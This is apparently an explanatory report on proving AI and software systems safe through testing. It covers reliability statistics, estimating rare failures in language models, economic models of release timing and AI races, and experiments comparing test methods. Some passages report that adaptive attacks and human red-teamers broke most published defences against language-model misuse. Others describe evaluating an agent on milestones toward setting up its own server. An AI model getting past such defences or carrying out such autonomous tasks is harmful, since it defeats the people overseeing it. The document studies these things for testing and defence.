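A system that handles ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them to meet the 10⁻⁹ target. Based on the fitted line, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate. The 23rd bug's predicted rate is 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, so finding it would take about 10¹⁴ inputs, or 340,000 years at normal speed. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

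The models don't remove the need for long tests, because the last bugs that testers have to fix cause failures almost as rarely as the target requires, so finding them takes almost as long as testing the finished program. The prediction also extends a line through six points across another eleven orders of magnitude, and nothing in the data shows that the line stays straight. Running tests faster than real time helps with slow systems, but finding the last bug in a system with one input a minute would still take 19 to 66 years at a thousand times normal speed, depending on the program. Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying together the failure rates of separately written programs, because testing can't establish that such programs fail independently at these rates.

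Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after considering more kinds of evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice. Each kind supports claims up to some limit, and combining them raises the limit, though often not by enough. When the evidence cannot show that a system meets its requirement, they saw a choice between deploying it with limited confidence, not deploying it, and setting a less strict requirement, at least at first. They regarded setting a less strict requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

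The same researchers found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether developers could trust the test equipment and the oracle (whatever decides if an output is right). A billion simulated miles don't test how a car handles a sofa on the road if the simulator never includes one. The researchers also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it.

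Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect reject failure probabilities for design faults, because demanding numbers that nobody can check invites self-deception. Aviation has largely followed this approach. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) reports that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and require a stricter development process when a failure would be more serious. Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components, and some of these would be easy enough to test. In Pai's example, a network warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign, and its share of the target is 2 failures in 10,000 flights. By the rule of three, about 15,000 flights without a failure would be enough to test this. The target is modest because the pilot is the main safeguard and the system is only a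 backup.

### Adding what engineers already believe

The rule of three leaves out what engineers learned about a car before its first mile, when they reviewed the design, ran simulations and checked the backup braking system. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But nobody has good grounds for specifying a prior in that much detail, so some of it is invented. When the data contain few or no failures, the invented details can determine the result.

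Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement of belief from the assessor. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to the RAND example, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the work. The assessor might say, "I am 90% confident that this car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver". In this example, the engineering goal ε is a failure rate of at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, and the probability θ that the car meets that goal is 0.9.

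Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. If the test has no deaths, this worst-case prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 10% just above p, the human rate that the developer wants to beat. Doubt just above p is the hardest to remove by testing, because a car only slightly worse than human drivers can also go many miles without a death, whereas the same miles would soon rule out a very dangerous rate.

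The assessor then updates. Before the test, the odds that the car is good enough are 9 to 1. Every clean mile favours the lower rate slightly, and after n clean miles the odds are about

9 × e^(n(p − ε))

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. Solving for n gives ln(19/9)/(p − ε), or about 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. The table shows how strongly the answer depends on θ. Its rows for θ = 50% and θ = 95% use the same formula.

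| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed to show it is at least as safe as them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Someone who starts at 95% needs no road test, so most of the reduction in testing comes from the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior largely on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by established methods. To set the number, the assessor should look at similar systems that passed similar checks, find what share later proved free of dangerous faults, and lower that figure somewhat in case the history is a poor match. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers were not collecting such records, including how often a property that someone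 had "proved" turned out to be false. A developer who picks 90% without this evidence is mostly assuming the result that the test is supposed to establish.

The method also cannot show, without further evidence, that the car is better than the engineering goal, however many clean miles it drives, because the prior statement gives no grounds for believing it. By the published formula, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million under the classical method. After a death, the worst-case prior is one in which a car meeting the goal would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against the belief that this car meets it.

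### When tests are not independent

A car that films a sofa for ten seconds might produce 300 images, but they amount to little more than one test, because a network that detects the sofa in the first image will probably detect it in the rest. Results from different drives can also be correlated when the drives share a route, a season or a type of traffic.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extended conservative Bayesian inference to include doubt about whether test runs are independent. In their model, x is the chance that any given run fails, and λ is the chance that a run fails if the previous one failed. If λ equals x, the runs are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. The assessor states how likely clustering is, and the method looks for the worst case.

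A longer clean record can therefore eventually lower confidence. Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that a system fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. Clean runs raise confidence in that claim at first. But a system that fails once in 100,000 demands should eventually fail, so millions of clean runs start to suggest that the runs are so closely related that the first success almost guaranteed the others. This could happen because the tests were all easy in the same way or because the oracle was missing failures.

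An assessor can believe that a very simple system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, has no faults at all. Confidence then levels off instead of falling. If the assessor assigns a 70% probability to perfection and 10% to clustering, clean runs can never raise confidence above 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. A driverless car that depends on machine learning cannot plausibly be perfect, so its developer has to show that the tests were varied and that the oracle works. A few isolated failures can help in the long run because they are evidence against clustering, but each one also requires much more testing.

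### New versions and new cities

A change to the system or its surroundings causes a similar problem. By the rule of three alone, a retrained network has no clean miles, because the earlier record belongs to a different system. Discarding all of it seems wasteful if the change was small. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a probability φ that the new version, or the same car in a new city, is no worse than before. Suppose the old version has already driven its 69 million clean miles:

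| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse (φ) | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A 1% doubt that the new version is as safe as the old one adds more than a quarter to the original test. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though there is more evidence than before. This is because the old version's test started from a 90% belief that it was a hundred times safer than human drivers, while the new version's test starts from the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. A developer that retrains every few months would have to drive these miles again each time, unless it has strong evidence from other tests that the update did no harm.

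### Choosing harder tests

Most driving is uneventful, so developers prefer to test difficult situations directly. A team can put a sofa on a closed track or in a simulator and test hundreds of variations in a day, instead of driving 10,000 kilometres to find one obstacle in the lane. This is often a much better way to find faults, but turning the results into a claim about safety on the road takes further steps. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) sets out those steps.

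The failure rate per scenario in real driving is a weighted sum,

θ = θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + … + θₙwₙ

where θᵢ is the failure rate in one kind of scenario and wᵢ is how often it occurs on the road. (This θ is a failure rate, not the prior confidence used earlier.) Tests can estimate each θᵢ, but the weights have to come from data on real traffic, and the earlier example of road debris showed how strongly the total depends on them. Within each kind of scenario, a team that deliberately picks the worst cases must also correct for having done so. A scenario that nobody thought of doesn't appear in the sum at all.

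The weights also affect when testing should stop. Covering a list of scenarios does not measure how much risk remains, though teams often stop once they have covered some share of the list. A team could also fix many bugs and barely improve safety. An old study of large IBM systems found that over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Testing by scenario is likely to find some faults sooner than ordinary driving would, and others later. Suppose a team divides its tests equally among 100 kinds of scenario, and the car has one fault. If the fault appears only in debris scenes, which make up 1 in 10,000 scenes on the road, the team tests those scenes 100 times as often as ordinary driving would. But if it appears only in left turns, which make up a fifth of scenes, the team tests them only one-twentieth as often.

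Simulation also raises the question of whether the simulated car fails as often as the real one. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which the real car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios (3.4%) and the simulated car has 45 in 2,000 (2.25%). The team wants 95% confidence that the two estimates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but gets only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91%. After the team improves the simulator, the simulated rate is 2.9% and the check succeeds. The team then runs 50,000 simulations and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a margin of about 0.15 percentage points.

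That margin applies only to the simulation. The team has accepted a gap of up to 2 points between simulation and reality, so the real rate is much less certain than the last figure suggests. The check also depends on near misses being fairly common. A sample of 500 real scenarios would almost certainly contain no deaths, so a simulator that left out the deadliest situations would match it perfectly. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models and development.

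### Forecasting rare language-model failures

Testers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times and, with access to the model, read off the probability of each word, which they can't do with a car. This lets them estimate failure rates well below what ordinary sampling would find.

Testers often collect only one answer to each question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when each was asked 10,000 times. Some of the increase could come from mistakes by the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request it would flag about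 63% of requests even for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

To avoid collecting so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal signals to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000 answers. Each occurrence then gets a weight of 0.0001. If 50 of 500 samples contain that answer, the estimate is 50 × 0.0001/500, or one in 100,000, which is the original model's rate. In their experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can shift the rate by several orders of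 magnitude, so an estimate for one question is a poor guide to the rate for similar ones.

The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce, a few samples may get enormous weights and make the estimate unstable. If none of those failures turn up in the sample, the estimate is too low. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

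Researchers can estimate the probability of even rarer events, but so far mostly in very small models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in models with one to four layers. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten multiply to one in a billion. Some older methods often found no failures and so estimated zero, while another tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu point out that overestimating can be preferable when a missed failure would be catastrophic.

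A developer also needs to know how a system will respond to questions that nobody has asked yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mainly at Anthropic, tests a way to predict this. The researchers first measure the probability that each test question produces the unwanted behaviour. They then take the ten highest probabilities and transform them so that, according to extreme value theory, they should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. Extending the line forecasts how risky the worst question will be in a much larger set. The researchers used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, and for misuse the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

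This is useful progress, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. Across tests of the worst misuse question, the forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error. The forecasts also covered question sets at most a thousand times larger than the test set, while a popular chatbot may get a million times as many questions as its developer tested. Above all, Jones and colleagues assume that future questions will resemble the test questions, but people trying to misuse a model will change their questions when the first ones fail.

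AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, add another complication. Developers often split a dangerous task, such as an agent setting up its own server, into milestones and test each from a prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked what it means if the agent fails every test. With k milestones, a small chance p of passing each one, and B attempts in total, the chance of finishing is roughly

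- B × pᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start
- (B × p)ᵏ/k! if the agent keeps its progress

With four milestones, a 0.001 chance of passing each, and 100 attempts, the agent's chance of finishing is about 1 in 10 billion if failures erase its progress and 1 in 240,000 if it can save its work. If the agent fails all forty tests, ten at each milestone, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing is at most 1% within 169 attempts if failures erase its progress, but only within 10 attempts if it can save its work. Both results assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared starting point, which the tests do not check.

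## Why a company may release before testing is finished

Proving a high-stakes system safe by testing alone can take longer than any company can wait, so every developer has to decide when to stop. Each extra week of testing usually finds fewer faults than the week before but costs about as much. Economists and software engineers have modelled this decision, both for a company on its own and for companies competing to release first. In these models, a company that calculates its own costs correctly can still release much too early from everyone else's point of view.

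### When another day of testing stops paying

Okumoto and Goel published the first solution in 1980, according to Nagaraju and Fiondella's *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*. A product starts with *a* faults, and testers find a fraction *b* of the remaining faults each day, so about *a* × e^(−*bT*) remain after *T* days. A fault that customers find costs the company *d* more than one that testers find, because of repairs, refunds and claims. Each day before release costs *c*, which can include the cost of missing a delivery date as well as the cost of the tests, according to Awasthi and Chaudhary's *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009).

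On day T, testing saves the company about abd × e^(−bT). The company should stop when this saving has fallen to c:

abd × e^(−bT) = c, so T = (1/b) ln(abd/c)

Suppose a product has 100 faults, testers find 2% of the remaining faults each day, and each fault left at release costs the company an extra $50,000. The first day of testing finds two faults and saves $100,000, and each later day saves less because fewer faults remain. If a day of testing costs $10,000, the company minimizes its costs by testing for about 115 days and releasing with about 10 faults left. If a rival is about to launch and this raises the cost of each day to $50,000, the company should stop after about 35 days, with about 50 faults left. At $100,000 a day or more, it should not test at all.

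These dates are best for the company, which may not pay for all the harm. Suppose each remaining fault costs $500,000 when we count injuries to patients or passengers.

| Cost of a day's delay | Cost of each fault left in | Best release date | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $50,000 (company only) | Day 115 | 10 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 (company only) | Day 35 | 50 |
| $10,000 | $500,000 (everyone) | Day 230 | 1 |

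Waiting from day 115 to day 230 would cost the company $1.15 million and save it only $450,000, although it would save society as a whole $4.5 million. The company's managers could therefore release on day 115 even if they were honest and had calculated correctly.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all faults as equally costly and equally easy to find. Suppose a driverless car has one fault that would cost $50 million in deaths and recalls, and each day of ordinary test driving has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it. A day of testing is worth $5,000. If it costs $10,000, the company should not test for this fault, even if it would have to pay for all the damage. But if a test track full of sofas and other debris makes the fault ten times easier to find, a day of testing there is worth $50,000.

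Nobody knows a or b in advance either. Nagaraju and Fiondella replayed the failure records of one software project in order and re-estimated the best release date as the data came in, as a manager would have to. Releasing the first time the formula indicated it would have cost 21% more than releasing on the best date. Waiting for 20 more rounds of estimates cut the excess to about 5%. They used only one data set and had to assume that the project had no faults beyond the 397 known ones.

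The basic formula also assumes that every repair works and adds no new faults, which is especially doubtful when the repair is retraining. It does not include a minimum standard of safety, though a company or regulator can add one. The thresholds in Article 9 of the AI Act would set such a minimum, because a product that failed them on day 35 could not go on sale, however much the delay cost.

Finally, the formula takes the cost of delay as given, but that cost depends largely on what rivals do. When a customer goes to a rival, the company loses much more than society does, because the customer still gets a product. Competition can therefore shorten testing without making early release any more useful to the public. The formula shows only the direction of this effect, so measurements are needed to find out how much deadlines shorten testing in practice.

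### A race with one winner

Falling behind could be especially damaging in AI, where Goldman Sachs estimates that spending on scaling will exceed $7 trillion over five years (cited in Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when e is 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

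Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and it would now win with a less safe AI, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

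s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI riskier. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from the published formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
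| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because teams can see when cutting safety would help them win. If everyone's capability is public and the top two teams are close, the second can overtake by cutting its precautions slightly, so the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. When enmity (e) is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Lowering e to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60% to 20% for five teams that know nothing about capabilities.

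However, adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Weaker teams take the most risks under these conditions, and having more teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. At μ = 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

The high risks in the table depend on strong assumptions. There is one prize, each team chooses its safety once, and at e = 1 a disaster is no worse for a team than losing. The market for driverless taxis is different, because the second company to launch can still make money and a company that causes a crash may have to answer to customers, courts and regulators.

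### When rivals can hold back

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the race between companies as a collective action problem. They would all be better off if they all tested properly, but each gains by cutting testing. Suppose two companies make $10 million each if both test fully and $4 million each if both cut testing. If only one cuts testing, it makes $12 million and the other makes $2 million. Each company earns more by cutting testing, whatever the other does, so both cut it and make $4 million each.

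Suppose the two companies now set up an industry body that fines a company $3 million if it alone cuts testing, but that collapses if both do. Cutting alone then pays $9 million, less than the $10 million each company earns when both test. If a company thinks its rival will test with probability p, it expects to earn 10p + 2(1 − p) million dollars from testing and 9p + 4(1 − p) million from cutting, so it should test if p is above two-thirds. Askell and colleagues list five things that favour cooperation. One is trust, which p represents here. The other four change the payoffs: more profit when both test, a smaller loss for a company that tests alone, a smaller gain from cutting alone, and a worse result when both cut.

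Such agreements need not limit competition on price or features. Askell and colleagues cite a US nuclear industry body that inspects plants and is generally considered more successful than a similar scheme in the chemical industry. They suggest this may be because a government regulator can impose real penalties.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that rivalry can also lead companies to release too late. In its model, two companies each choose between releasing now and testing for another period. Suppose both build on the same underlying model, so their products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe product brings $100 million in profit per period across the market. A company that releases an unsafe product incurs $450 million in liability and then withdraws it. Releasing now therefore loses $10 million on average (0.8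 × 100 − 0.2 × 450), while another period of testing would reveal any danger.

Both companies would do better if both waited. But if a company that releases alone keeps 80% of the later market instead of half, its head start is worth $24 million on average (0.8 × 0.3 × 100), more than the $10 million loss. Both therefore release now, and each expects to make $35 million instead of the $40 million it would have made had both waited. If the early company keeps only 60% of the market, the head start is worth $8 million, and releasing early pays only if the other company does too. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

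The opposite can happen when tests are less accurate. A company may then prefer to let its rival release first and learn from the rival's accidents. If both companies prefer to wait, neither may release, even when early release by both would have raised their joint profit. So competition does not always lead to too little testing. To predict its effect, a regulator has to consider how much a company gains by releasing first and how accurate the tests are.

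*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more recent model that also changes the conclusion about information. In this model, two companies keep adjusting their speed as they watch each other, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. When the risk of disaster is low, they race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader will pause to let safety research catch up. Hiding progress makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can use information about a rival to decide whether to cut corners, but not to respond if the rival speeds up later.

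Requiring more safety work may not be enough if companies can still choose their speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a scenario where three racing companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising the share of computing power that each devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers this to about 54%, but the companies also speed up their other research, which cancels part of the benefit. A common limit on research speed, with the safety share left at 5%, lowers the risk to 6%. The 75% is an assumption, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

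### Liability, reputation, insurance and customers

Several forces lead companies to test more by raising d, the cost to the company of each fault it leaves in. In the earlier example, doubling d adds 35 days of testing, and doubling the cost of delay removes 35 days. Stronger liability can therefore offset commercial pressure, but only if it raises d by the same proportion as the pressure raises the cost of delay.

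Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of failures. They expected these forces to be weaker for AI, but they wrote in 2019, before most laws aimed at AI developers.

Liability gives a company reason to keep testing only to the extent that injured people can recover their losses. Most cannot prove a defect or never sue. If they recover a tenth on average as a result, a fault that does $500,000 of harm costs the company $50,000, and the best release date for the company moves from day 230 to day 115. The EU's new rules on proving defects should narrow this gap, but a company still cannot pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 billion causes a $10 billion accident, it cannot pay for most of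 the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident.

Full liability is not always best either. For a company without rivals, Choi and colleagues calculate the ideal liability as D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is what customers gain for each dollar of profit. If customers gain $3 for each dollar, the company should pay a quarter of the harm. If it paid for all the harm but kept only a quarter of the benefit, it would hold back some products that were worth releasing. Liability at this level still does not stop two rivals from rushing for a head start.

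Insurance can strengthen these incentives or weaken them. If an insurer charges less for well-tested products, a developer that skips testing pays more this year, not just in a lawsuit that might come years later. But if careful and careless developers pay the same premium, the careless ones have less reason to improve, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Setting the right premium for a new kind of system is hard because insurers have few past failures to learn from.

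Reputation matters most when customers can tell which developer was at fault and can buy from someone else. A hospital is in a fairly strong position because it can ask for test results and try an alarm on its own patients before paying. Most chatbot users cannot judge how well a developer tested its model, and pedestrians do not choose which company's self-driving cars drive past them.

A serious accident can also damage careful companies along with the one that caused it. In the extreme case, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that with enough competitors, companies race to build human-level AI even when reaching it has a negative expected value for them, because staying out would not protect them from a catastrophe that a rival caused. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that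 this may be why some companies ask for regulation that would bind them too.

### Releasing in order to learn

Companies also have a safety argument for releasing before testing is finished, because some faults appear only in real use. For example, a fleet of self-driving taxis will eventually encounter a sofa on the road, even if no tester thought of it. Companies use staged release to try to find such faults while few people are exposed to them. The term can also mean releasing a smaller model first and larger ones only if no meaningful misuse follows, as in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023).

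Suppose a fault causes one crash per million kilometres, each car drives 200 kilometres a day, and engineers need ten days after the first crash to find the fault and stop the cars. A fleet of 5,000 cars covers a million kilometres a day, so it would have about 11 crashes before engineers stopped it. A fleet of 50 would have its first crash after about 100 days and probably no more in the next ten days.

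Choi and colleagues value this kind of learning as the chance that the product is unsafe multiplied by the liability that the company later avoids by withdrawing it. In their model, this value falls to zero if the company cannot withdraw the product. A taxi company can call its cars back to the depot after a crash, which prevents further crashes but does not undo the first. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

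A small first stage can also miss the fault. In the example, there is a 37% chance that the 50 cars drive for 100 days without a crash, and the company might then expand to 5,000 cars with the fault still in place. Starting with more cars would reveal the fault sooner but would also put more people at risk.

Some people exposed to an early release have no say in it. A passenger chooses to ride in a new driverless taxi, but a cyclist beside it cannot avoid being part of the trial. Even if the company sincerely wants to learn how to make the taxi safer, it also gains customers and data, so it has a commercial reason to expand sooner than the safety evidence justifies.

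In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how to regulate a company that knows more about a technology than the regulator does and may not bear all of its harms. They assume that expanding the technology's use is irreversible, and that people learn about it both by using it more widely and by waiting for delayed side effects to appear. The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how much use can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company can still expand more slowly if it has private doubts. For example, a city could license 50 self-driving taxis at first and allow more only after they have driven a set distance and a set number of months have passed. The distance requirement would help reveal faults that depend on how much the cars drive, and the waiting period would allow time for problems such as worn sensors or winter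 roads.

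## Experiments on finding failures before release

Faults found during a staged release can harm the people exposed to them, so it matters how many a developer can find beforehand. Researchers study this by applying different test methods to the same system, or by giving testers different tools, and counting the failures found with each. These experiments can show that one method finds failures that another misses. They provide weaker evidence of how many failures remain, because nobody has a complete list of the system's failures to compare the results with.

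### Held-out data and subgroups

Developers usually test a learned component by setting aside some labelled examples before training and later measuring how often the finished model gets them right. These examples usually come from the same collection as the training data, so they can share its gaps. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the old scores were a poor guide to how often a model would be wrong on new photographs. Models that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one too.

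An average can also hide a group of cases that the model handles badly, so testers compute separate results for each group. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues did this in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), for a network that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the network gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs had already been treated with a chest drain. The network scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without one, whom a hospital most needs to find. The original labels did not record drains, so somebody had to suspect the problem and relabel images before testing for it.

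### Behavioural suites and metamorphic tests

A behavioural test suite lists what a system should be able to do and provides a small set of tests for each ability. For a language model, the list might include handling negation, names and the order of events. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool for writing such suites, and evaluated it in a study of 18 people with experience of language software. Each had two hours to test a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Those working without help found 2.2 serious problems on average. Those given a list of capabilities to test found 5.5, and those also given templates for generating many similar sentences found 6.2.

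Most of the gain therefore came from the list, which took almost no effort to provide. But the groups were small, the participants rated the severity of their own findings, and the model is no longer current. The study is stronger evidence that testers overlook whole categories without a prompt than that CheckList would triple the problems found in a current model. Zhou proposes a similar structure for assistants in regulated software, with a separate set of tests for each kind of risk, but does not compare it with other methods.

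Metamorphic tests change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, such as by mirroring a road image. Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun applied the idea to Baidu's Apollo driving software in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (2019). They took 1,000 laser scans of roads and added random points outside the area where the car could drive, which should not make an obstacle in the road disappear. The software reported fewer obstacles in 27 of the scans when they added ten points, and in 335 when they added 1,000. They found these errors without anyone having to label obstacles. The numbers are not failure rates for real driving, because real dust and reflections do not scatter points at random.

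### The dispute over neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds some threshold for at least one test input. The reasoning is that if no test has activated a neuron, the tests could have missed a fault in the behaviour it contributes to. The researchers' tool searched for inputs that both raised coverage and made similar networks disagree, and it found thousands of errors.

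Test suites with higher neuron coverage do not necessarily find more defects. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested the link directly by generating test suites with different amounts of pressure to raise coverage. Suites with higher coverage exposed fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of faults detected was associated with the variety of the test images but not with coverage.

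On present evidence, a developer should not offer high neuron coverage as a reason to stop testing. Some experiments do support coverage, because deliberately misleading images activated neurons, or produced ranges of neuron output, that ordinary images had not. But an input can be unusual for the network without resembling anything on a road. The studies also count faults differently. A hundred misread images might have a hundred causes or one, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped similar errors to avoid counting the same fault repeatedly.

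### Simulators and human attackers

The result of a simulated test can depend on the simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the same scenarios for a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. Both exposed real weaknesses, but they differed in which scenarios ended in a safety violation and in how the cars and pedestrians moved. Running important scenarios in a second simulator is a fairly easy way to find such differences, although both simulators can still omit the same hazard.

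In adversarial testing by people, often called red-teaming, testers try to make the system fail and adapt when an attempt doesn't work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with fixed tests on 12 published defences against misuse of language models. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human participants in a competition with prize money defeated every defence they faced. Passing a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand a determined attacker. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how many users would cause it.

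### Why a long run of actions needs its own tests

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and email. Suppose a hospital agent looks up a patient's weight, waits for a blood test, and then drafts an order for a dose based on the weight. A nurse corrects the weight while the agent is waiting. The lookup, the calculation and the order form all work correctly and pass their tests, but the dose is wrong because the agent used the old weight.

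Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Some agents notice and repair their mistakes, which raises the chance of a correct final result, but others build on their mistakes.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents strain the assumptions of ordinary testing. An agent can behave differently in two runs from the same starting point, and it can fail because of the way its planning, memory and tools interact. Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are hard to turn into a pass mark. Outside services change, and an agent's memory can alter its behaviour over weeks. The paper surveys 262 papers on validating such systems, of which 105 mainly concerned behaviour in a task and only 14 concerned whether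 a system stays acceptable over time. One reviewer screened the papers, and the counts measure attention rather than quality. Still, developers will find few established tests of how an agent behaves after many weeks of use.

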